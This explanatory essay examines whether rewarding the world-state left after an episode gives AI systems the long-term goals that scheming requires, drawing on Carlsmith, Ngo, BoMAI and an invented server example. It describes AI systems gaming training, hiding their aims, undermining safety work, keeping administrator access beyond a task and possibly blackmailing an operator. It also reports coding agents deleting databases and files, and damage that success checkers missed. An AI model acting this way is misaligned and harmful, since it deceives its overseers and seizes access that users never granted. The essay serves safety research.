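# Whether rewarding the state left after an episode gives AI systems the long-term goals that scheming needs

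## Short episodes, scheming and rewards for the state left behind

In AI safety research, scheming is a kind of deception in which an AI system performs well in training in order to help itself, or other AI systems, gain power later. Researchers worry that scheming could arise without anyone planning it in a capable system that understands how its developers train it and has goals that extend well beyond its current task.

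One reason to doubt that AI systems will scheme is that developers train them on tasks that last minutes, hours or perhaps days, and adjust them according to how those tasks went. That process does not reward a system for caring about next year, and a system that does not care about next year has little reason to deceive anyone to influence it.

But developers also want their systems to leave things in good order. One way to encourage this is to add a post-episode term, a part of the reward that depends on the state of the world when the task is over. The question is whether such a term gives systems the concern for the future whose absence was reassuring.

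### How training changes a system

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and score. The system in training, which researchers call the model or the agent, follows a policy: a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. In a modern AI system a neural network computes these probabilities, and the numbers inside the network, its weights, determine what they come out to be. The agent acts. Some process outside it, such as a person, a program or another model, looks at what happened and returns a number, the reward. A training algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that actions with high reward become more probable. This shift is a gradient update. In its simplest form it reads:

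new weights = old weights + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. ∇ is the gradient, the direction to move the weights to make the action more likely. G is the reward that the algorithm credits to the action, and α is a small number that keeps each step short. Practical algorithms usually subtract an average from G, so that an action with below-average reward becomes less likely. An action's consequences affect the update only through G, so anything that happens too late to affect G has no effect on the update.

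*Scheming AIs* (2023), a report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, stresses that an update of this kind makes high-reward actions more likely but leaves open what goals, if any, the model acquires. A model rewarded for collecting gold coins might come to pursue gold coins, reward itself, or something else that went along with both during training. Carlsmith uses "goal" in a modest sense, for models whose behavior makes sense as planning toward an objective based on a picture of the world, and he grants that even this is a substantive assumption about future systems.

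### Two meanings of "episode"

Reinforcement learning usually divides experience into episodes, each running from an initial state to a final one. Carlsmith points out that this description leaves open how to choose those two states, and he separates two ideas that people tend to blur when they use the word "episode".

The intuitive episode is whatever natural-seeming unit the designers call an episode, such as one game for a chess program or one conversation for a chatbot. The incentivized episode is the period after an action in which consequences can causally affect the updates that the action receives. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, no update can depend on anything that happens after July 1, so the incentivized episode lasts at most six months. It can be much shorter: if an agent has ten minutes to gather coins, and the algorithm counts them and updates the weights immediately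 afterward, the incentivized episode is ten minutes long. Carlsmith counts only ordinary causal influence, in which the consequence comes before the update, so a supervisor's prediction of a later consequence does not lengthen the episode, however accurate it is.

Designers choose the intuitive episode when they decide what to call an episode. The incentivized episode depends on how the training algorithm works, and the two may not match. As Carlsmith understands it, the standard architecture of language models gives them an incentive, during training, to spend some of their computation on later words, even if designers call the prediction of a single word an episode. Experiments with simple agents have also found incentives that carry over from one nominal episode to the next. He therefore advises developers to examine a training process closely, and to run experiments on it, before they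 assume they know where its episodes end. When he writes "episode" without an adjective, he means the incentivized episode, and the argument about scheming depends on that meaning.

A beyond-episode goal is a goal about what happens after the incentivized episode has ended. The episode's boundary does not by itself prevent a model from developing such a goal, even though the training updates respond only to what happens within the episode. In the ten-minute coin task, a model that aims to get as many coins as possible in those ten minutes might gather the same number before the count as a model that aims to get as many as possible ever, and the updates would then treat the two models alike.

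### What scheming requires

Scheming is a special case of training-gaming, which means using an understanding of how training works to score well. Carlsmith compares a training-gamer to an engineer who works for good performance reviews instead of working to make good widgets. One such engineer might simply like good reviews. This engineer corresponds to an on-episode reward-seeker, an AI system that wants a high score on the current episode and nothing later. Another engineer might want good reviews in order to get a raise and eventually buy a nicer house. A schemer resembles this second engineer, but it wants high scores in order to gain power for itself or other AI systems. A model that sought high reward so that its developers would get raises would also be gaming its training for an ulterior purpose, but it would not be scheming by Carlsmith's definition, because it would not be seeking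 that power.

He names three prerequisites:

- Situational awareness. The model understands that it is a model in training, what the training rewards, and roughly how the world works.
- A beyond-episode goal. The model cares about consequences of its actions that fall after the episode.
- A judgment that training-gaming serves that goal. The model concludes that scoring well now will lead to more power later, for itself or for other AI systems, and that this power will advance what it cares about.

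Carlsmith expects the first of these, situational awareness, by default in advanced systems that do real tasks with live internet access, because it is useful there and the information it requires is easy to get. Most of his doubts concern the other two.

The usual explanation of why a high score would lead to later power is goal-guarding, in which the model performs well so that training does not change its goals. In a toy case that Carlsmith borrows from Evan Hubinger and colleagues, developers are training a robot to go to location A, but its long-term aim is to reach location B. If it heads for B during training, updates will alter it until it prefers A. So it goes to A until the updates stop, then to B. This plan makes sense only if the robot cares about what happens after the updates stop.

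An on-episode reward-seeker can be dangerous too. It will feign good intentions whenever that earns reward, and over a long enough episode it might even try to seize control of the reward process. Carlsmith still considers schemers worse. Unlike a model that cares only about the current episode, a schemer has a motive to hide its aims on every test that might expose them and to undermine, early on, the work of making later AI systems safe. The danger therefore depends a good deal on whether training produces beyond-episode goals.

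### The argument from short episodes

The case for thinking that it usually will not runs as follows.

1. Updates never directly reward a model for caring about events after the episode.
2. When such caring leads a model to give up reward within the episode, updates make the behavior less likely.
3. Beyond-episode goals are therefore unlikely to arise and last.
4. Without a beyond-episode goal there is no scheming.

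So scheming is unlikely. Carlsmith gives the first two premises among his reasons against expecting beyond-episode goals, and he treats both as true by the definition of an episode. He illustrates the second with a model that has five minutes to solve a math problem. Suppose the model's main goal is for the problem to be solved at some point, and it calculates that its best chance is to write an impassioned letter urging the world to solve it within the century. It spends its five minutes on the letter, gets no reward for the problem, and the update pushes it away from doing so again. Developers can strengthen this pressure by deliberately giving a model chances to trade present reward for later gains, then training it not to. The fourth premise follows from the meaning of "scheming".

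Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, gave a recent version of the argument in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. He said developers will not run reinforcement learning over trajectories a year long, but "over a week or a month at most". The default prediction should then be a system that takes whatever chances it finds to get a high score by the end of the week, whereas taking over the world is a strategy for much longer-term goals. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, applies similar reasoning to models that aim to do well in training and evaluation. It argues that many of these models would not care about events years away, because their performance in training depended only on more immediate consequences.

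Neither Shah nor Carlsmith treats this argument as a proof, and its weak point is the step to the third premise. Updates that never respond to later events do not reward concern for those events, but they do not remove it either, as long as it does not reduce reward within the episode. Carlsmith gives a reason to think such concern might already be there, which is that goals may have no time limit unless training gives them one. A situationally aware model may also turn down a tempting chance to give up present reward for future reward because it sees what the trade would lead to. Shah likewise concedes that deceptive habits from short tasks might generalize to long ones and says he knows of no argument that rules this out, but he does not think it is what one should predict. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed, situationally aware model of somewhat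 better than human ability, trained by standard methods on varied, long-horizon tasks. He called the number a gut estimate and listed training on shorter tasks among the fairly simple ways that might lower it. The argument from short episodes therefore makes scheming less likely, by an amount that depends on how well its premises describe the way developers actually train models.

Adding a post-episode term to the reward bears on premise 1 because it makes G depend partly on the condition in which the agent leaves the world. Designers include the term because of what that condition will mean for people later. The term can be read as a reward for caring about later events, or as a reward for one more fact about the episode's last moment, which would leave premise 1 intact. The effect on premise 2 is easier to state. An agent that gives up some task reward to leave a better state behind may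 now get that reward back through the term, and where it does, the updates no longer discourage the sacrifice.

### Why designers would score the final state

Leaving the future out of the reward altogether is also risky, because an agent rewarded only for its task has no incentive to avoid damage that the score does not register, and agents with access to real systems can do a lot of damage. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a small software company, along with its backups, in a single call to the company's cloud provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, which drew on the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. In July, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, in a statement quoted by the programmer Simon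 Willison (2026) on his blog. Most often, the user had given the agent full access to the machine without protective restrictions. To create a temporary folder, the agent tried to redefine the setting that points to the user's home directory, and then deleted the home directory by mistake.

As far as anyone can tell, these were blunders, and they aren't evidence that either agent noticed the harm and ignored it. The difference matters less to a designer than it might seem, because a score based on the state of the disk afterward would count against the deletion whatever caused it.

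People who measure agents' performance can miss less dramatic damage. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) compared the complete state of a simulated workplace system before and after each run, then checked the changes against the verdict of the system's own success checker. On the study's main task, three models produced 20 damaging runs. In 18 of them, the agent left a record's status field alone but altered something else, such as its description or closing notes. The checker passed all 18 because it was designed to look at the fields named in the task, and the damage was in other fields. Training on its verdicts would have reinforced these damaging runs along with the clean ones. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls this kind of harm "collateral damage", meaning changes an agent makes during an ordinary task that the user did not authorize.

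Designers can also care about effects much later than the next time someone opens a file. Carlsmith observes that a lab may train a chatbot to be harmless using only short conversations, yet want it to refuse help with a bomb even if the bomb would not go off for a decade. Likewise, people who give an AI system a short task don't want it to poison the next century's drinking water along the way. Carlsmith thinks human overseers may be able to prevent some such outcomes by working out the long-run effects of what a system does or proposes. A reward term for the state left behind would shift part of the work of preventing them into training.

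Some existing practice comes close to this. *ClawsBench* (2026), a test of office agents in simulated workspaces, scores a run by comparing the contents of the databases before and after it, with partial credit for partial success and penalties for unsafe changes. The agent's route to the final state doesn't affect the score, which the paper says can serve as a training signal as well as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a reward that was used in training. Earlier versions of this coding model had been more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across a user's own edits. OpenAI therefore added a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the model worked, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. This reward was for the model's conduct during the run, not strictly for the state left behind, but the edits mattered mainly because the user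 would still want them once the model had finished.

### The objective, and a server with three possible actions

In general form, an objective with a post-episode term is a sum:

R = r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) + λ × f(final state)

The terms r(1) to r(T) are the rewards at each step of the task, from the first to the last. The function f turns the final state into a number, and the weight λ sets how much that number counts relative to task reward. If λ is zero, only task reward counts. If f is 1 when a set of files is intact and 0 otherwise, then intact files are worth λ points of task reward.

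The training algorithm treats the last term as some extra reward at the final step. The formula requires only that f depend on the final state and nothing earlier. So f could be a program that opens the files and checks whether they work, or an estimate of how well everything will go from that moment on. In either case, f can't detect harm that leaves no trace in the final state. For example, an agent could give itself access to a private folder, read the contents and then remove the access. For this reason, *Task Success Is Not Enough* checks every change an agent makes along the way against a list of what the user permitted.

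An invented example illustrates the objective. An agent has one hour to clear a backlog of jobs on a company's server, and its task reward depends on how many it finishes. It has three options. Action A is the fastest but overwrites files that other programs need. Action B avoids overwriting those files but finishes fewer jobs. Action C also avoids overwriting them, but the agent spends part of the hour arranging to keep administrator access to the server after the task ends.

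| Action | Task reward | Files at the end | Administrator access at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | broken | not kept |
| B | 8 | intact | not kept |
| C | 6 | intact | kept |

With no post-episode term, the agent picks A. The other programs fail the next morning, after the hour has ended and the update has run, so the failure doesn't affect the reward. Administrator access is useless to an agent that cares only about this hour, though it could be very useful to one with plans for the following week. An agent that chose C because of such plans would earn four points less each time, and the updates would steer it back toward A.

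## The view that valuing later states supplies the missing goal

A designer who wants to keep the agent away from action A could score the final state by how well things will go from then on. One view holds that rewarding this score gives the agent the long-term goal that the argument from short episodes assumed it would lack. The agent still works for only an hour, but its reward now depends on what that hour makes possible afterward, so training favors the choices that an agent would make if it cared about the following weeks. The best support for this view is an undisputed mathematical result.

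### How one number can replace the whole future

Imagine an agent with no time limit, which tries to maximize

r(1) + r(2) + … + r(T) + r(T+1) + r(T+2) + …

The first T rewards fall within the hour and the rest come later. Suppose the state of the world at the end of the hour contains everything about the past that can affect what happens next. The agent's actions during the hour can then influence the later rewards only by way of that final state. Write V(s) for the continuation value of a state s, which is the total future reward the agent can expect from s onward if it keeps acting as well as it can. When the agent plans its hour, it doesn't need to add up the later rewards one by one, because V(final state) is already the most it can expect from them. So

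best possible total = highest expected value of [ r(1) + … + r(T) + V(final state) ]

where the agent chooses only how to act in the first T steps. The right-hand side is the objective with a post-episode term, with f equal to V and λ equal to 1. A short-horizon agent with this objective therefore makes the same choices during the hour as an agent with no time limit, except that the two may settle ties differently.

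For a one-step episode, this is the Bellman equation, which equates the value of a state with the best available sum of the next reward and the value of the next state. Many reinforcement learning algorithms work by solving it approximately. Applying it T times gives the Bellman identity above for an episode of T steps.

An endless sum of rewards may not come to a finite number. The usual remedy is discounting, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γ^k, where γ is slightly below 1. The identity still holds if the designer discounts rewards within the episode the same way and sets λ to γ^T. With γ at 0.99 and an episode of 60 steps, the value of the final state would be multiplied by about 0.55.

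Researchers also adjust end-state values deliberately. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) treats the value of the final state as a setting to tune. In its example, an agent can circle between two states forever or leave for a third, which ends the run. The rewards in each lap add up to slightly less than zero, so the undiscounted losses grow without limit, but with discounting, circling scores better than leaving. A high enough value on the end state reverses this, and the best policy for the discounted sum is then also the best for the undiscounted total. The end value here is a constant, not a forecast, and the paper is not about scheming, but the example illustrates how the value placed on the end of a run can change what an agent does at every step before it.

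### The server again

In the server example, let the continuation value be the number of points the agent could earn on the same server over the following weeks. The figures are again invented. After A, the broken programs stop the work, so the agent can expect 0 points. After B, it has a working server and ordinary permissions, and it can expect 5. After C, it can use its administrator access to put its own jobs ahead of everyone else's, and it can expect 20.

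| Action | Task reward | Continuation value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| C | 6 | 20 | 26 |

The agent now keeps administrator access, though nobody told it that access was desirable. Access scores well because it helps the agent earn future reward. It would also help with many other aims, so most honest estimates of what the agent could go on to achieve would assign access a high value.

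Reducing the weight λ does not make the agent choose B, the action the designer wanted. If λ is below 0.2, the agent goes back to A and breaks the files, and if λ is above 0.2, it chooses C. This happens because any weight large enough to make up for B's unfinished jobs gives an even larger reward for C's administrator access.

The term also changes how training treats an agent that chooses C because of its plans for the following week. That choice used to lose the agent four points but now earns the highest score available, so the updates reinforce the choice without discouraging the plans behind it. This makes premise 2 much less reassuring. Premise 1 looks weaker too, since the agent earns 20 of its 26 points for what it will be able to do later.

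### Ngo's argument about feedback

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, reached a related conclusion in a 2020 essay, *Arguments against myopic training*. Myopic training reinforces each action only for its consequences within a short period, which is a single step in the strictest form. Some safety proposals use it, partly in the hope that the agent will not plan far ahead. Ngo's objection starts from the fact that a supervisor who must score an action immediately has to judge what it will lead to. Overwriting a file, for example, does no visible harm when it happens.

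Suppose some reward function captured exactly what people want. The ideal one-step score for an action would then be its Q-value, the total reward to expect if the agent takes that action and acts as well as possible ever after:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + V(next state) ]

This is again the objective with a post-episode term, for an episode one step long. In both ordinary training and myopic training with ideal feedback, an agent does best by estimating Q-values and choosing the action with the highest one. In a complicated world, estimating them well will probably require reasoning about distant consequences, because the feedback depends on those consequences. Myopic training therefore need not produce myopic thinking.

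One reply is that a human supervisor does not have to give ideal feedback in this sense. If she sees the agent arranging to keep administrator access, she can rate the action poorly, however much reward the access would bring later. People who favor myopic training add that small mistakes in her feedback are less likely to encourage a catastrophe than small mistakes in a reward that the agent pursues over a long period. This reply has some merit, but a designer who can recognize the unwanted action could also penalize it in an ordinary reward, so much of the protection comes from recognizing the action, not from the short horizon. And a supervisor who wants her agent to be as effective as its competitors will be under pressure to approve whatever leads to valuable states, which often includes gaining resources and access.

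*Non-myopia stories*, an essay on how models might come to care about events after training episodes, applies Ngo's point to a programming agent. In each episode, the agent adds a feature to a company's codebase, and a programmer scores the feature by guessing how many new users it will bring. During training, the agent learns to simulate the feature's release and count the users the company would have afterward. If its counts agree with the programmer's guesses, this method earns high scores, and training reinforces it. The agent then chooses features for their effect on user growth long after the episode, even though no episode lasted that long.

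The story is hypothetical, and its last step is open to question. The essay treats an agent that picks actions for their expected later effects as having a long-term goal. But the same agent might simulate future users only to predict the programmer's score, in which case it would drop the simulation as soon as something else predicted the score better. Ngo's argument does establish that the agent may need a detailed picture of the future and practice in planning with it. An agent with both would be closer to a beyond-episode goal than one that had never needed to think past the hour.

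### Carlsmith on training for long-term goals

Carlsmith starts from the model's goals rather than from the mathematics of optimal choice. He expects strong incentives to build systems that pursue long-term results, because people want to use powerful planning for aims such as making a company as profitable as possible in a year. He considers two ways of training such systems.

The more obvious way is to lengthen the episodes. With month-long episodes, training directly penalizes a model for ignoring the effects of its actions over the next month. Carlsmith points out that training on Earth can't directly penalize a model for ignoring its effects on distant galaxies in the year five trillion, so the basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies to month-long episodes as much as to five-minute ones.

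Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. His most concrete reason is that a neural network's goals may arise from a tangle of habits, beliefs and patterns of attention, rather than from a planning engine into which training can insert any aim. A schemer would then need many of these to point toward the future. A model with a lot of practice on month-long tasks would already have some that do, since it would be used to reasoning about distant consequences and would predict them better. More speculatively, it might also spend more time thinking about things beyond the episode, and its goals could then attach to those things. Carlsmith also has what he calls a very hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a month or a year is more likely to optimize over the indefinite future, though he says it is not clear to him how to justify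 this. Even without a goal beyond the episode, longer episodes make an on-episode reward-seeker more like a schemer, because plans that take weeks can now bring reward before the episode ends.

Training on long episodes is also too slow. A developer who wants a model to maximize profit over a year can't run thousands of year-long attempts. The developer can instead keep the episodes short and reward the model for behavior that seems to be leading to the desired result, watching the consequences for as long as is practical and estimating the rest. This is very close to a post-episode term that scores the final state by its expected future, and most of the support Carlsmith gives the view comes from his discussion of this case.

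A prediction does not lengthen the episode, so this training still specifies a goal within it. The developer hopes the model will come to care about the later results anyway. Carlsmith remarks that one could describe this as deliberately causing a goal to misgeneralize, that is, to extend beyond what the training signal covers. If this works, the model has a beyond-episode goal because its developers tried to give it one.

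Carlsmith has three reasons to worry about what comes with it.

One argument for this view is that the training directs the model's thinking toward the future, and so may foster the same habits as long episodes do. Another is that the length of the episode no longer limits how far ahead the model looks. In month-long training with observed results, the model has no incentive to consider effects beyond the month. When a judge scores an hour's work by its likely effects over ten years, the limit depends on how far ahead the judge looks, and a judge who cares about the next century can extend it to a century while the episode stays an hour long.

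Carlsmith's remaining worry is that the developer's estimates of long-term results will be noisy. A developer may be able to tell that a model's behavior will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether it will seriously harm other people in the process. A reward based on the actual results after three years could reflect that harm. A reward based on the developer's estimate can't, so training may reinforce a model that wants profit without the harm about as much as one that wants profit even if it seriously harms people. Carlsmith also mentions honesty: a developer might be relying on a commitment to honesty within the model's long-term goal to prevent scheming, with no way to check that the model has it. In the server example, a judge who sees only an efficient, well-maintained machine would have the same trouble telling an agent that wants the company to do well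 from one that wants to stay in charge of the server.

Carlsmith also sees reasons why this training might turn out better than it sounds. To give the model the long-term goal, the developer has to prevent it from learning to please the judge instead, which would make it a less ambitious training-gamer. And if the judge is good enough at recognizing behavior that leads to the desired result, and hard enough to manipulate, a model that pursues that result will earn the maximum reward or close to it, so training-gaming would offer little advantage. Carlsmith compares this to an employee whose supervisor assesses long-term profit so well that the employee gets the best reviews by pursuing profit and never thinking about the supervisor. Even so, he concludes that training for long-term goals by either route makes goals that motivate scheming more likely.

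Carlsmith resists the further inference that a system that produces good long-term plans must have a long-term goal. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and doesn't know how. An AI system suggests the next step, and she rewards it according to how good the step looks. The system's only goal is that immediate reward. If she can recognize a good step, its best strategy is to suggest steps that really do lead to the billion. Its suggestions then show a lot of foresight, but it has no goal for next year. If she is poor at recognizing good steps, Carlsmith expects plans that look good and fail rather than plans for a takeover. The Bellman identity concerns what an agent chooses, and two agents can make the same choices with different goals.

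### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) works out in detail what it would take to keep an agent uninterested in the outside world. The paper starts from the expectation that an agent with almost any goal will tend to seek power, because power makes most goals easier to reach. It then describes an exception called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence).

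BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and enters rewards between 0 and 1. No information can leave while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open it, the episode ends first, and BoMAI receives a reward of 0 for every step that remained. The case for its safety then takes four steps:

1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to maximize reward in the current episode.
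2. It cannot affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then the operator has already given all the rewards for that episode.
4. Influence over the outside world is therefore useless to it as a means to reward.

Cohen and colleagues go beyond this sketch because an agent acts on what it believes. BoMAI might suspect that its real reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that would later change the number. It would then have a reason to influence the outside world. They therefore define a benign world-model. A world-model is the agent's internal account of how its actions lead to observations and rewards, and it is benign, roughly, if the reward in an episode does not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause.

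BoMAI is designed to prefer world-models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. This is meant to steer it toward benign models, since a model that tracks the outside world as well as the room should need more memory. As the preference becomes stronger, the probability that BoMAI will at some point settle on benign world-models and keep to them provably approaches 1. The proof assumes that the true environment is among the models BoMAI considers, that accurate models that are not benign need more memory than the true one, and that nobody tampers with the computer. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run, and the guarantee covers only the long run. Still, the proof shows that the result depends heavily on keeping the outside world from affecting reward.

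The third step of the safety argument fails if the episode's reward includes a post-episode term based on the state of the outside world after the door opens. Some of the reward then arrives only after the agent's actions have had their effect outside, so power over the outside world becomes useful to the agent, which the box was meant to prevent. The proof fails as well. A perfectly accurate world-model would have to represent reward as depending on outside events, so it would not be benign, and the assumption about memory would require the true model to use more memory than itself.

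The operator could instead estimate the later state before opening the door. All the reward would then be given inside the room, so the causal argument would still hold. BoMAI would have an incentive to persuade the operator that things will go well, but not to make them go well. However, the Bellman identity applies however the later state's value is obtained, so if the operator's estimate were exact, the highest-scoring actions in the room would be those that lead to the most valuable world outside it. The sealed-room example supports the view most directly when someone observes the later state, and much less when a fallible person predicts it.

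A later design by the same three researchers shows the care needed when a score depends on outside events. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes a version of BoMAI that tries to inform its operator. At the end of an episode, the operator states how likely some event is, and a log later records whether it happened. The agent's objective is the logarithm of the probability the operator gave to the actual outcome. If the operator said 90 percent, the score is about −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. An agent that could influence the event would then have a strong reason to make it happen.

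Cohen and colleagues avoid this by having the agent predict the log as though its own actions had no effect on it, so that it never considers rigging the outcome. They add that without the box, the agent would still have an incentive to gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster. A designer who wants an agent to leave the world in good order can't use this method, because the purpose of a post-episode term is to make the agent take account of its effect on the later state. An agent that believed it had no such effect would go on choosing action A.

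Indifference to the outside world creates its own risk, which helps explain why a designer might add the term anyway. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI could try to blackmail its operator by threatening damage outside, and would have no reason to call off the threat, since its objective gives no weight to what happens there. They do not think this is extremely dangerous, because BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing.

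### How closely a term has to track future value

The identity holds exactly only when f equals V, and nobody can compute V for a company's server, let alone for the world. But a term that measures continuation value poorly can still reward the agent for keeping access. With λ at 1, the agent prefers C to B whenever C's final state scores more than 2 points above B's, and prefers C to A whenever the gap is more than 4. If the term gave C's final state a crude estimate of 8 points when the true figure was 20, C would still total 14 against 13 for B.

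The reward term does have to give some credit for access, or for whatever other form of power is available, and the terms used in practice may give none. Comparing a database's contents before and after a run doesn't estimate how much reward anyone could earn later, and neither does rewarding a system for leaving a user's edits alone. A check of whether the files are intact scores B and C the same, so C only loses reward by leaving two more jobs unfinished.

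Even a judge who tries to estimate the future may estimate something other than V, which in the Bellman identity is what this agent could earn if it went on acting. If the company's own staff take over the server after the hour, a judge could ask how well they will be able to run it. The agent's administrator access wouldn't help them do that, and a sensible judge would probably count it as a security problem. The view is therefore strongest when applied to terms that approximate the agent's own continuation value, which the designs most like current practice don't try to measure.

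## The view that a narrow, externally scored check leaves the argument standing

A narrow end-state check is a post-episode reward term that tests a fixed, limited fact about the final state and takes its score from something outside the model. For example, a program might open a server's files and report whether they work, which doesn't require predicting anything about the coming weeks. One can argue that adding such a check doesn't defeat the argument from short episodes, because training still never responds to anything that happens after the check.

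### Where the episode ends

This view relies on Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode, which covers only those consequences of an action that can affect the training updates it leads to. Suppose the agent's hour on the server ends at 3 p.m. At that moment a program tests the files, the training algorithm adds the result to the task reward, and the weights change. If the files break at 3:05, that can't affect the update, which has already happened. The incentivized episode therefore ends when the program reads the files, and their condition at 3 p.m. is a fact about the episode, just like the number of finished jobs.

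Designers care about the files because people will need them the next day, but that reason doesn't affect the training update. The reward depends on the condition of the files when the check reads them, so it would be the same if somebody wiped the server a minute later.

Carlsmith's definition is general, and applying it to a reward for the final state is an inference. Cohen and colleagues published an argument of the same form about their sealed room, where every reward arrives before the agent can affect anything outside.

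Developers of tool-using agents already score final states in this way. *ClawGym II* (Song, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to work with files and programs inside isolated computing environments called sandboxes. When a run ended, a verifier scored the final state of the workspace, and that score became the reward for the whole run. The system then destroyed the sandbox. *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark for similar agents, counts a run as a success only if the agent has made the required persistent changes and preserved the relevant existing state. A user would want those changes to last, but the score depends only on the state at the end of the run.

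Destroying the sandbox also keeps administrator access gained in one run from raising the score in the next, which could happen if both runs used the same server. Carlsmith describes a similar game in which each day an agent can either take 1 point of reward for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. In experiments on games of this kind, a basic algorithm that adjusts the policy directly learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings, sometimes learned to give the points away, even though it was set to ignore later days. A developer who wants the episode to end at the check therefore has to make sure that it does, and using a fresh environment for each run helps.

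### The server with a deduction for broken files

Suppose the designer of the server agent deducts 5 points if the files are broken at 3 p.m.

| Action | Task reward | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: overwrites files | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| B: leaves files intact | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| C: leaves files intact, keeps administrator access | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The agent picks B, as the designer wanted. Any deduction above 2 points has the same result. No deduction makes C the best action, because B and C leave the files in the same condition and C finishes less work. But when the term measured continuation value, no weight made the agent choose B.

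The check also preserves about half of the pressure against long-term plans. An agent that chooses C because of what it could do with access next week scores 2 points less than it would have with B, so the updates steer it toward B. Before the designer added the check, the best alternative was A, and the same choice scored 4 points less.

However, the check does not discourage administrator access itself. If the agent could keep access without spending time on it, C would tie with B at 8 points, and the updates would not favor either. To prevent this, a designer would need a second check, such as the list of permitted changes in *Task Success Is Not Enough*.

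### Four properties of the check

A narrow, externally scored check combines four properties: its subject is fixed, its size is bounded, it is read early, and the model does not control the scorer. Carlsmith discusses time limits and modest goals, and Cohen and colleagues discuss the timing of rewards. Separating the four properties to see what each contributes to the case for a final-state check is an inference from their work.

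Early reading keeps premise 1 true. Updates never directly reward a model for caring about events after the episode, because no update can depend on events that happen after the score is final. But early reading allows almost any kind of score. A judge could look at the server at 3 p.m. and award points for everything the agent will be able to do with it next month, and the agent would go back to choosing C.

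The check's fixed subject rules out that judge. The designer decides in advance that the check will test whether certain files work, so the agent gets no credit for anything else that might be useful later. This protects premise 2, that updates discourage a model from giving up reward for the sake of later events. An agent gets back the task reward it gives up to protect the files, but not the task reward it gives up to gain access.

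A bound on the term's size limits how far an agent would go for it. Carlsmith contrasts a model that tries to maximize the number of paperclips across all of time and space with one that has to make between three and five paperclips by 5 p.m. today. The second model can achieve more than 99 percent of its goal without a destructive grab for power, at least if it is not arbitrarily capable. The file check is similar, since the agent earns no extra points for improving files that already work. Carlsmith adds that a modest goal can still lead to excess under intense optimization. A model that has to solve a math problem correctly might use enormous computing resources to check its answer repeatedly. A goal can also be bounded in size but not in time. Keeping five files intact forever is a small goal at any given moment, but an agent could pursue it indefinitely.

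A scorer outside the agent's control keeps the reward tied to the files. If the agent could write its own grade, it would have no need to protect them. The scorer also has to keep the grade fixed once it is recorded, which is difficult. Cohen and colleagues first describe the rewards in their sealed room as set in stone by the time the door opens, then correct "stone" to silicon, "a famously mutable substrate". They conclude that a reassuring diagram of causes and effects does not guarantee that the agent will behave safely. An outside scorer also does not shorten the agent's horizon, since it could still grade the agent on the next hundred years.

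### A test of difference in kind

A general concern for the future might seem to be just more of what the check rewards. One way to test this is to ask whether an agent that maximized the trained objective would give up anything to affect what happens after the score is fixed.

Suppose the program has tested the files and recorded the result. The agent then learns that another program will delete them at midnight, and that it can prevent this by giving up a tenth of a point. An agent that maximizes task reward minus the deduction for broken files will refuse, because the deletion won't affect its score. An agent that cares about the company's future will give up the tenth of a point if it cares enough. Weakening that concern reduces how much reward the agent would give up, but the amount reaches zero only when the concern disappears, so by this test the two objectives differ in kind.

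Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, provide a formal counterpart. They represent a decision problem as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. One point in the diagram is the agent's decision, and another is its utility, the quantity it tries to maximize. They ask whether it would matter to the agent if it could choose how its decision influences some variable X while the decision's other effects stayed the same. If it would, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on X. The condition is that, for every optimal policy,

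E[ U, with X as action d would make it ] ≠ E[ U ]

where E is the expected value given what the agent knows, U is utility and d is an action it could take. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and on from X to utility.

In the server example, arrows lead from the agent's action to the files at 3 p.m. and from there to the score. The action also affects the files at midnight, but no arrow leads from those files to the score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on them. It may still change them as a side effect. Everitt and colleagues allow that every optimal policy might change a variable in the same way without any incentive to control it.

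Everitt and colleagues apply the theorem to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The system has an incentive to influence its users' opinions, because some opinions lead to more predictable clicking. If designers instead reward it for the clicks that a separate model of the original user predicts, changing the user's opinions no longer affects the reward, but the system still has a reason to recommend interesting posts. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method shows which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, and that it requires the designer to know which arrows belong in the diagram.

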